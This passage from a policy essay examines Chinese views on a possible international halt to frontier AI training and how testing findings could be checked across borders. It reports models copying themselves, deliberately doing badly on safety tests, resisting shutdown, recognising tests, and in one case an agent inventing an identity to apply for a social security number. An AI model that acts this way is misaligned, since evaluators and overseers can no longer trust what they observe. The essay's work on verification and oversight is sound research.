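- be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines.

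Most of these lines concern what a model can do. A model that could copy itself unaided would cross the first line even if it never tried to, so an evaluator could find a breach before anything went wrong. The line on power concerns a model's actions, and two honest evaluators could easily disagree about what "unduly" means.

The proposed enforcement was stricter than anything Beijing has offered. Countries would lose access to global markets unless international auditors found that their regulations met global standards. Chinese regulators, not the auditors, would apply China's rules to Chinese models, but Beijing would have to let outsiders judge whether it regulated AI well enough.

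The scientists came closest to the treaty's halt in Venice that September. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) describes early-warning thresholds, which are levels of ability that suggest a model is nearing a red line. A developer whose model crossed one would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument that would convince other scientists that the design is safe. States "could require that independent experts approve" the safety case before any further training. Under that requirement, training would stop unless the experts were satisfied. The signatories offered this requirement only as an option and left each state to choose its own experts.

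In the same text, the scientists asked states to work towards "mutual recognition and commensurability" of their safety frameworks, and proposed an international body to bring the national authorities together. Mutual recognition would mean accepting one another's rules as equivalent, but a government could do that and still reject a particular finding.

By the dialogue's July 2025 meeting in Shanghai, the signatories no longer treated the danger as wholly in the future, writing that some existing systems had already shown "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* summarises their three requests: developers should have to provide assurance of safety before and after release; countries should agree on red lines that others can verify, with an international body to coordinate;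 and researchers should work on systems that are safe by design.

The fifth dialogue, in London in April 2026, was mostly about people misusing AI. The scientists warned that groups with very few resources would gain some of a state's hacking abilities within a year, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). They asked governments and developers to set thresholds for AI systems' hacking ability that would trigger tests and a delayed release, under a "legal compact" rather than voluntary promises alone. They mentioned loss of control only at the end, as one of several later risks, and said the trouble in cybersecurity should serve as a warning of them.

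Delaying a release works quite well against misuse, because criminals can't use a model the company hasn't released. It does little about a model that might escape during training. So the scientists asked for less in 2026 than in 2023, probably because they were discussing a different danger, and there is no sign that they withdrew the earlier requests.

### How far the signatories speak for China

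Yao signed all five IDAIS statements. The lists for the first four show 43 signatures from 25 people working in China. Four signed at Ditchley, 13 in Beijing, 11 in Venice and 15 in Shanghai. Some of the signatories, including Yao, Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin, also contributed to Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), along with staff from Huawei and Ant. The document includes a section on assessing the risk of loss of control.

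The lists of signatories can't show what share of Chinese AI researchers agree, because the organisers invite people who are likely to be interested and everyone who comes knows that a joint statement is the aim. But the lists include people with a commercial reason to stay away. The head of Zhipu AI and ByteDance's head of research signed in Beijing, Zhipu's chief scientist signed in Venice, and a founder of the model developer StepFun signed in Shanghai. Nobody from DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot appears on the first four lists, although a halt would be as likely to affect them.

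The signatories' official standing has grown a little. At Ditchley they were all academics or heads of research institutes. In Beijing they were joined by Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, and Xue, who advises the State Council. In Shanghai the signatories included two people from CAICT, a government think tank, one of them the director of its AI institute. Both endorsed the claim that AI systems already undermine human control, though still as individuals.

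Officials have listened to the scientists. After the Beijing meeting, senior officials and company heads discussed existential risks with them, and the officials "expressed enthusiasm" about the red lines, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an account from the research nonprofit FAR.AI. The organisers have reason to describe the meeting warmly, and private enthusiasm doesn't commit the officials to anything. In July 2025 Geoffrey Hinton met Chen Jining, Shanghai's Party secretary and a member of the Politburo. Concordia AI notes that the official summary mentions safety but not which risks they discussed.

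Concern from outside this circle is probably better evidence. Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025. Three months later, at the Shanghai conference, he warned that once AI took charge of its own training it could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". He added that countries or companies that deployed AI faster might gain a temporary advantage but would weaken human oversight. Concordia AI knew of no earlier public remarks by him about such risks, and he is not on any of IDAIS's first four lists.

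### The Chinese case for carrying on

Other influential people in China are less worried, or worried about something else. When American officials raised runaway AI in Geneva in May 2024, the Chinese delegates treated it as an academic question. That same month Robin Li, the head of Baidu, told a conference in Paris that human-level AI was more than ten years away and that he feared the technology was improving too slowly. Progress since then has made his forecast look less likely, but many executives would still share his fear.

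Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, has a more technical objection. He compares systems that learn from huge amounts of data to parrots, which repeat what they hear, and thinks real intelligence is more like a crow working out how to crack a nut. If he is right, building larger language models does not bring loss of control closer, and halting their training would be a serious mistake. Despite his doubts about language models, he urged the government in 2023 to give general AI the priority that China once gave its nuclear weapons and first satellite.

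Chinese security specialists often worry more about falling behind than about losing control of AI. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) describes an essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank with close ties to the security authorities. Its writer rejected developing AI first and governing it later, accepted that scientific innovations could cause catastrophes, and wanted to keep AI from people who would use it to build weapons. But the writer also listed China developing AI more slowly than other countries as a risk, and did not explicitly discuss loss of control. Someone who counts slower development among the risks could see a halt as dangerous in itself.

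A common position lies between these two. Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by a Tsinghua security centre, argues that stronger safeguards need not make a model less capable, and that repeatable third-party tests would make safety spending a worthwhile investment. An official who believes this would want better tests and safeguards, and might never see a reason to choose between safety and progress. The World Internet Conference's report describes catastrophic risks as insufficiently understood, which also points towards more research.

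Geopolitechs wrote in September 2025 that Chinese academics were still debating AI governance intensely, but that the government had become much more cautious and many of the discussions seemed to have limited influence on policy.

### What officials mean by control

Still, Chinese officials have talked about the danger for years. In July 2023 Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that people must be able "to press the stop button at critical moments". Zhang was asking for the ability to stop, and he did not say who would decide when to use it. His statement appears in a collection by MIRI, which campaigns for a halt and selected encouraging statements.

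At Davos in January 2025, vice premier Ding Xuexiang was blunter about the race, calling reckless competition in AI a "gray rhino", meaning a large and obvious threat that people ignore. Concordia AI points out that Chinese officials have rarely applied the term to a specific risk, and that in finance it tended to go with real government action. But Ding presented safety as a way to develop AI faster. He compared AI to a car on a highway and said a driver without working brakes can't step on the accelerator with confidence.

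That year the government also added AI safety to its national emergency plan, listing it with other risks to monitor, such as animal epidemics and financial anomalies. The plan treats AI as one more hazard to watch and contain. This practical approach could eventually provide the monitoring that a halt needs, but officials who deal with epidemics normally wait for an outbreak before ordering closures.

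Xi went further than previous speakers when he opened the Shanghai conference in July 2026. He said that AI was advancing at a staggering speed and that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". The head of the Party was using the scientists' term, although officials also use it more loosely, for a technology that spreads faster than governments can regulate it. Xi made four proposals in the speech, which was printed in People's Daily (2026), and the first was about openness and innovation. He wanted humans to stay in control of AI and China to have more of it, and he did not suggest that these goals might conflict.

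### Where development would have to stop

A government could hold all these opinions and never order a halt. It would be more likely to order one if it or its companies had written down a point at which training must stop.

TC260, the national committee that sets cybersecurity standards, has come closest to an official list of dangers. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) set out general principles, and Geopolitechs reports that even this version covered the extreme case of AI becoming self-aware and escaping human control. Version 2.0, from September 2025, added more than 30 measures for developers and users, such as kill switches and ways to return to an earlier version of a model. These would help a company stop a misbehaving system. The official announcement describes a technical document and mentions no level of danger at which a company would have to use these measures.

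Companies have made similar promises. The 17 firms that signed China's safety commitments in December 2024 promised dedicated safety teams, rigorous testing, data security, secure infrastructure, openness to outside oversight and research on frontier safety. An updated version in July 2025 added a commitment to international cooperation, and five more companies joined, including the phone maker Honor and the telecoms company ZTE. The update also changed the research commitment to cover "preventing safety and security risks in frontier fields", without defining those risks. CAICT published 43 examples of how companies were carrying out the commitments, which Concordia AI found rather generic.

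Three Chinese companies, including Zhipu, signed the safety commitments from the 2024 Seoul summit. Under them, each company sets its own thresholds for severe risk and promises not to develop or release a model if it can't keep the risk below them. These companies have therefore accepted in writing that they might have to stop, though nobody can force them to keep the promise.

The most detailed Chinese text is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which the Shanghai AI Lab wrote with Concordia AI. The first version, from July 2025, sets red lines and earlier warning lines for several dangers, including self-replication, strategic deception, collusion between AI systems and AI research that escapes human control. A model that crosses a warning line needs stronger safeguards, and if it crosses a red line, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both. The lab then tested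 18 leading models and judged that none had crossed a red line.

| Text | What would make a developer stop | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 2024, with three Chinese signatories | Severe risk that the company can't bring below its own threshold | The company |
| Chinese companies' commitments, 2024 and 2025 | Nothing specified | Nobody specified |
| TC260's framework, version 2.0, 2025 | Nothing specified in the official announcement | Nobody specified |
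| Shanghai AI Lab's framework, 2025 | Crossing a red line, though withholding the model may be enough | The developer |
| Xi's speech, 2026 | Nothing specified | Governments, through laws and warning systems |

Only the Seoul commitments and the Shanghai framework set a point at which companies should stop, and both are voluntary. The Shanghai framework is probably more useful for a treaty, because Chinese scientists wrote it and it covers loss of control in detail. However, its "or both" wording lets a company choose between halting deployment and halting development, so a company could keep a dangerous model off the market, continue training its successor, and still claim to have followed the framework.

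### When Western developers asked to slow down

Chinese responses to the Western appeals of 2026 show both the shared worry and the lack of trust. The Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* reports that on 29 July more than 1,300 AI developers and company leaders warned that they "could be close to automating AI research", which might speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it. China's leaders dismissed Dario Amodei's September appeal as fearmongering.

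That same month TC260 published version 3.0 of its framework, which gave a very similar warning. As MIRI quotes it, the committee wrote that AI had shown a "self-accelerating trend", including recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. It said that whether the technology might outrun human control "demands attention and vigilance". It also listed deception and disobedience among the risks of AI models, and covered industry reports of models resisting shutdown, deliberately doing badly on tests and breaking out of containment.

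So Chinese officials could take the danger seriously when their own experts described it and still suspect the motives of an American who did the same. This favours arrangements in which a Chinese body gives the warning. But TC260 also made a different request from Amodei's, asking for vigilance rather than a slower pace.

Zeng Yi is the clearest Chinese supporter of a halt. He signed the March 2023 open letter asking all laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In April 2026, on a panel with the American senator Bernie Sanders, he said there was no scientific evidence that superintelligence could be kept safe enough, and no practical method for doing so. He held these views before CnAISDA existed, and the government has not adopted them.

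### How much a shared fear is worth

Agreement on the danger could still matter a good deal, because it affects how officials react to the next alarm. The earlier examples assumed an official who thought there was a 10% chance that the Shenzhen model was dangerous. An official who shares Robin Li's outlook might start at 0.1%. Suppose that honest institutes with the same error rates as before test the model independently, and each raises the alarm:

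| Belief before any test | After one alarm | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6% | 34% |
| 2% | 14% | 57% | 91% |
| 10% | 47% | 88% | 98% |

An official who fears a lasting loss of ground would halt if the Americans halted too and the official's estimate of the chance that the model was dangerous rose above 30%. Starting from an estimate of 10%, one alarm would be enough. Starting from 2% it would take two, and from 0.1% it would take three, by which time the model might have finished training. Yao and Zheng could therefore make a halt much more likely by persuading officials beforehand that such models can be dangerous, even without seeing the Shenzhen model.

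Persuading them that a particular model has crossed a line is harder, and one earlier case was something like a test of this. In December 2024 Pan Xudong of Fudan University and his colleagues reported that a model from Alibaba had made a working copy of itself in 90% of their trials, and one from the American company Meta in 50%. They concluded that both had passed the red line on self-replication. Neither company halted, and Alibaba released a new generation of models the following spring. Pan signed the IDAIS statement in Shanghai in July 2025.

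The result was less alarming because the researchers had given the models tools and told them to make the copies, whereas the Beijing red line forbids copying without human approval and assistance. A copy on a laboratory machine is also far from an escape. Seven months later, the Shanghai AI Lab tested for the same danger, placed most models in its safest category and found that a few reasoning models had crossed its warning line. Two respected Chinese teams thus reached different verdicts on the same red line, although they agreed on the danger and no foreigners were involved.

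The disagreement would be even harder to settle if the first finding came from abroad. Under the proposals in the IDAIS statements, a developer answers to the regulators or experts of its own state. Those who signed in Beijing wanted multilateral institutions with enforcement mechanisms, but they did not propose that an institute in one country could stop a company in another. Yao and his colleagues have endorsed roughly a Chinese halt based on Chinese evidence. That would be enough for a treaty that obliged China to test its own model after a foreign warning, but not for one that let the network decide. None of the five statements addresses whether the company should have to pause while Chinese scientists checked a report from the network that the Shenzhen model had copied itself. Asking the signatories that question could show whether they would go further.

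## Whether a finding can be checked across the border without exposing the model

Even a Chinese official who fears loss of control would want to check a foreign institute's warning before acting on it. The institute might have faked the result, made a mistake, or set up the test so that a harmless model looked dangerous. Under the wider halt in the Observatory's 2024 outline, a finding about the California model would oblige Beijing to stop its own companies' training, which would give it a strong reason to repeat the test itself.

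Repeating a test is fairly easy if the developer has published the model's weights. A Chinese institute could download them and run the model on its own computers without asking permission. It could check that it had the same model as the foreign institute by comparing hashes, which are short strings computed from a file. Changing even one number in the weights would change the hash. CAISI and UK AISI could test DeepSeek V4 Pro independently because DeepSeek publishes its weights.

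The leading American companies mostly keep their weights secret, as any company would during training. A Chinese institute would have to trust the American institute, get access inside the company, or find a way to learn the result without seeing the model.

### How closely the network's own tests agree

Members of the network have run three joint tests, mostly on models with public weights, to practise their methods. They found that even friendly institutes can get different results from the same model file.

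In November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) gives their scores on a set of school maths problems and on a reading test that includes questions the text doesn't answer:

| Institute | Maths (% correct) | Reading (score out of 100) |
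|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 |

The three teams swapped code and logs, read the model's answers together, and traced the gap in maths to the software that picked out the final answer and to limits on how much the model could write while reasoning. The gap in reading involved no mistake. The Americans had the model reason step by step and spent longer refining its instructions, while the others gave it basic instructions. If a treaty had set the danger threshold at 80, only the American institute would have found that the model crossed it.

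Rivals would struggle to settle such differences the same way, because logs of a model breaking into a bank are much harder to share than logs of one doing school maths.

The next exercise, in early 2025, covered ten languages. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes put harmful requests to two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. Another AI model marked the responses, and the people who checked its marking disagreed with it on 18.9% of the Japanese responses and 10.6% of the Mandarin ones. Canadian testers also found that a question about copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested for wrongdoing, because the copyright had expired in Canada. Beijing and Washington differ far more than this about what an AI model shouldn't say, but they would probably find it easier to agree that a model shouldn't copy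 itself to an outside server.

The July 2025 exercise is the most relevant to a halt because it tested agents, which use tools and carry out tasks on their own. Nine members took part, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, but the United States did not. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages, including Mandarin, Farsi and Kiswahili. In one task, the agent had to post tweets from a file, one of which contained a password. A safe agent would leave that tweet out or ask the user about it.

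*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the larger of two models behaved safely in 33% to 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller in 14% to 35%. Some of the safe results were misleading. The Canadian testers thought the models sometimes did less harm in Farsi only because they were worse at using the tools.

Two other models marked the agents' behaviour. One gave different marks from the human markers on 15% to 36% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. The human markers sometimes disagreed with one another too, for example about whether an agent may send a patient's personal data to a doctor without removing the name.

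Britain led the part on hacking, and the British, Australian and EU institutes ran the tests. They gave two open-weight models 119 puzzles, with ten attempts at each, and then changed one setting at a time. Raising the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, from 0.55 to 1.15 cut one model's average score on the easier set of puzzles by about 39%. On around half of those puzzles, each model succeeded in some attempts and failed in others.

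Faults in the test environment showed up in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. In one puzzle, the instructions named a file that didn't exist, causing four of ten attempts to fail. Faults like these make a model look less capable than it is, so an institute could clear a dangerous model by accident.

The institutes divided the work rather than each doing all of it, so the exercise mostly compared settings and markers, not countries. Seah and colleagues' main analysis shows Model E getting worse as temperature rose, but their list of key findings names Model F instead. This inconsistency hardly matters in an exercise about methods, but a similar mistake in a halt determination could stop the wrong company.

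Several points of agreement the members published in February 2026 would help with these problems. According to UK AISI's summary, evaluators should decide whether they are measuring a model's best performance or its ordinary performance, which would have explained the gap in reading scores. They should also check transcripts for faults before relying on a result, describe each evaluation separately, and test in more than one language. NIST calls the agreement a "preliminary consensus".

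*Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models*, the guidance that followed from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources in July 2026, defines automated evaluations as repeatable tests that score each item without direct human judgement, often by using another model as the marker. The 2025 results suggest that this works least well for agents, whose behaviour would matter most in a finding about loss of control.

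### Checking a model that stays secret

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) identifies three difficulties in evaluating a foreign model. The evaluators must have the right model, the process must protect both sides' secrets, and the tests must measure what they are supposed to. The possible methods differ mainly in how they handle the first two. Beijing could use these methods if it doubted an American finding about the California model, as could Washington if it doubted a Chinese all-clear on the Shenzhen model.

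The simplest method is a sealed test set. Chinese experts write a set of problems, keep the answers secret and publish a hash of them, so that they can't change an answer later. The company runs its model on the problems and hands over the responses, which the Chinese experts grade after revealing the answers. They learn how well the model does on problems that its developer couldn't have used in training, and the company gives away only the responses. Evaluators could do this today, since CAISI already keeps tests such as PortBench private. But the Chinese experts can't tell which model wrote the responses, and they need new problems every time because the company has seen the old ones.

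Observers would learn more by watching the test. The two sides agree on a script, and the company loads a version of the model whose hash it has already published. An observer draws tests at random from an agreed pool. The company's staff run them while the observers read the output, and both sides sign the results. The observers learn how that file behaved in those tests. The company reveals the outputs, part of its offices and some hints about how the model runs.

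A full evaluation requires much more than that. According to Future of Life Institute (2025), the EU's code of practice expects companies to give outside evaluators access that includes the model's internal activity, its private reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards.

A watched test needs political permission but hardly any new technology. Scher and Thiergart think physical access can often substitute for technical tools that don't exist yet. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft US-China agreement, takes the same approach. It would give inspectors continuing physical access to AI chips at first, while engineers developed tamper-resistant monitoring to build into them.

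The observers would still have to take the company's word that the file was the model it was training and not a less dangerous one. Interviews with staff and protected channels for whistleblowers might help. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes both, since they are simple and have precedents, but leaves open how well they would work, because that depends on how many people are in on a deception and how loyal they are.

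A jointly controlled facility would let the Chinese experts run the tests themselves. Both governments would inspect and guard a small computing centre, perhaps in a neutral country. The company would bring the weights in encrypted form, the Chinese experts would bring their tests, and only the agreed results would leave. The experts could try new situations as they thought of them, without telling the company what they planned to test.

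The facility could also help show that the weights came from the real training run. A company saves many versions of a model as it trains, and the facility could repeat a few randomly chosen stretches between saved versions to see whether training from one version produces the next. If a company had falsified 10% of the stretches, and repeating a false one always revealed a mismatch, repeating 20 would expose the company about 88% of the time.

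The company would take a large risk, because it would have to bring in its weights, its code and some of its training data, and could lose all three if security failed. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order", and Baker and colleagues list it among the things governments still have to build.

Proof from the hardware would give away the least. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that runs only approved programs and keeps its contents unreadable from outside. The process might go like this:

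1. The company publishes a hash of each version of the model that it saves during training.
2. The Chinese experts encrypt their tests, and both sides approve the program that will run them.
3. The chip decrypts the weights and the tests inside the protected part, where neither side can read them.
4. The chip releases the agreed result with a digital signature that covers the hashes of the model, the tests and the program.
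5. The Chinese experts check the signature and compare the model's hash with the published one.

They would learn the result, which files produced it, and almost nothing else. Nvidia already offers a basic version of this technology. Scher and Thiergart expected minimal versions of the whole process to be available soon, but doubted that existing chips were secure enough against a well-resourced state.

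A signature is also only as trustworthy as the chip's maker, and Beijing might not trust an American chip's signature for an American model. Baker and colleagues suggest attaching separate devices that both sides have examined to the connections between chips. These could be fitted to existing hardware, but the strongest versions would need redesigned equipment. Baker and colleagues expect a determined state to get round both technologies until researchers make substantial progress. Cryptographers can also prove mathematically that a computation ran correctly without revealing its contents, but for a model this large the proof would take far more computing than the test.

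### The Joint Verification Experiment

No rivals have yet tried any of these methods on an AI model. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem with nuclear explosions. They had signed a treaty in 1974 that limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but neither had ratified it, and the Reagan administration said the Soviet Union had probably broken the limit.

Much of the quarrel was about how to measure Soviet explosions. American analysts estimated their size from seismic waves recorded far away. The rock under the main Soviet test site, in what is now Kazakhstan, carried those waves better than the rock in Nevada, so the Americans could overestimate the size of a bomb. Moscow preferred to rely on distant seismic stations, but Washington wanted to bury a cable near the bomb and measure how fast the shock wave crushed it, which meant sending Americans to the Soviet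 site.

They agreed to try both methods on the same explosions. The Americans set one off in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and the Soviets another at their own site on 14 September. Teams from both countries buried cables at each site, while seismic stations recorded the shocks from a distance. Negotiators wrote both methods into a new protocol, which the two presidents signed in June 1990. The protocol let the host block electrical signals in the cables that might have revealed the weapon's design. The treaty took effect that December, 16 years after its signing.

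The experiment worked partly because it did not test either government's compliance. The two governments had arranged the explosions for the experiment, at sizes within the limit, so a surprising reading would have meant a fault in the method, not a violation. They had also agreed on the limit long before, whereas China and the United States have not agreed on one for AI.

An AI version could start with two open-weight models, with each country choosing one made by its own companies. A Chinese and an American institute would both test the two models, each using its own method and then the other's, and would swap logs to find out why the results differed. Each institute could then send a team to repeat the tests in the other's laboratory. Neither side would expose a secret model, and both would probably discover problems like the one in Singapore's maths score before anything depended on the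 result. The network's pilot took about two months, though its members trusted one another.

Somebody would have to pay for the later stages. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) suggests that if the US government took over the development of human-level AI, it should set up a dedicated verification project and work with other countries on shared standards. Baker and colleagues want governments and companies to run pilot programmes and pay people to try to break the technology.

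The comparison with 1988 has a serious flaw because an AI model may behave differently if it recognises a test, whereas a bomb explodes with the same force whether or not anyone is measuring it.

### Checking a finding about loss of control

Some dangerous behaviour is easy to check. If the American institute reports that the California model copied itself to an outside server, observers can look for a working copy there without having to interpret the model's behaviour. Deception is much harder to check, because someone has to read the transcripts and decide whether the model was misleading its testers or was confused.

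Even when a behaviour can be counted, two honest institutes may reach opposite verdicts by chance if it is rare. Under the earlier made-up rule, a model is too dangerous if it copies itself in more than 2 of 100 trials. Suppose the California model does so 3% of the time. An honest institute running 100 trials would find it too dangerous only about 58% of the time, so two such institutes would disagree about half the time. With 1,000 trials and the same 2% line, they would disagree only about 6% of the time. A treaty should therefore require more trials when a result falls close to the line, or Beijing and Washington may suspect each other of fraud when their results differ only by chance.

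This is how the four methods compare for a finding about behaviour:

| Method | Can it repeat the behaviour that caused the alarm? | Can Chinese experts try their own situations? | When could it start? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed test set | Seldom, because there may be no right answer to mark | Only in writing, before the test | Now |
| Watched test | Yes | If the company agrees to run them | As soon as the company admits observers |
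| Joint facility | Yes | Yes | After both governments build and trust one |
| Proof from hardware | Yes, if a program can score the result | If both sides approve the program | Probably after years of research |

For now, the watched test looks like the best choice. Watching a repeat of the test could convince a suspicious Chinese official that the American institute had been honest. Chinese experts would add independent evidence about the model if they could also run different tests of their own. A joint facility is worth building for that reason, although a company might let visitors run a few extra tests on its own machines.

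The company would have to keep a copy of the exact version of the model that caused the alarm, along with the settings and transcripts. Training would change the model within days, and without that copy, observers who failed to reproduce the behaviour couldn't tell whether the first test had been wrong or the model had changed.

Findings are harder to check when models notice that they are being tested. In the English part of the July 2025 exercise, the larger model seemed aware that it was in a simulation at least twice and the smaller one at least five times. One agent invented an identity and used it to apply for a US social security number, while describing the task as an exercise and advising the user to run such simulations responsibly. The 2026 International AI Safety Report also cites evidence that some models deliberately do badly in safety tests, according to the newsletter *2026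 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026).

A sceptic could challenge an alarm by arguing that the model knew the server was fake and was only playing along. Testers can respond by making the situation more realistic and seeing whether the behaviour continues. This would work best on the company's own systems, with the tools and data the model normally uses. A joint facility would protect the weights better, but the model might behave differently in an isolated room with unfamiliar tools. Observers would have stronger evidence if the company caught the model copying itself during ordinary work, because they could check the company's records and interview the staff who found it.

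An alarm is much easier to check across a border than an assurance of safety. If the California model copies itself in front of Chinese observers, they have seen something that needs explaining. But when the Shenzhen model behaves perfectly in front of American observers, it may be safe or it may have recognised the test, and they cannot tell which with any of the four methods. This matters for the burden of proof, which the Observatory's proposals left unsettled. A rival can at least ask to see the danger for itself if the institutes must show that a model is dangerous, but if the developer must show that its model is safe, a foreign government has no good way yet to check the claim.
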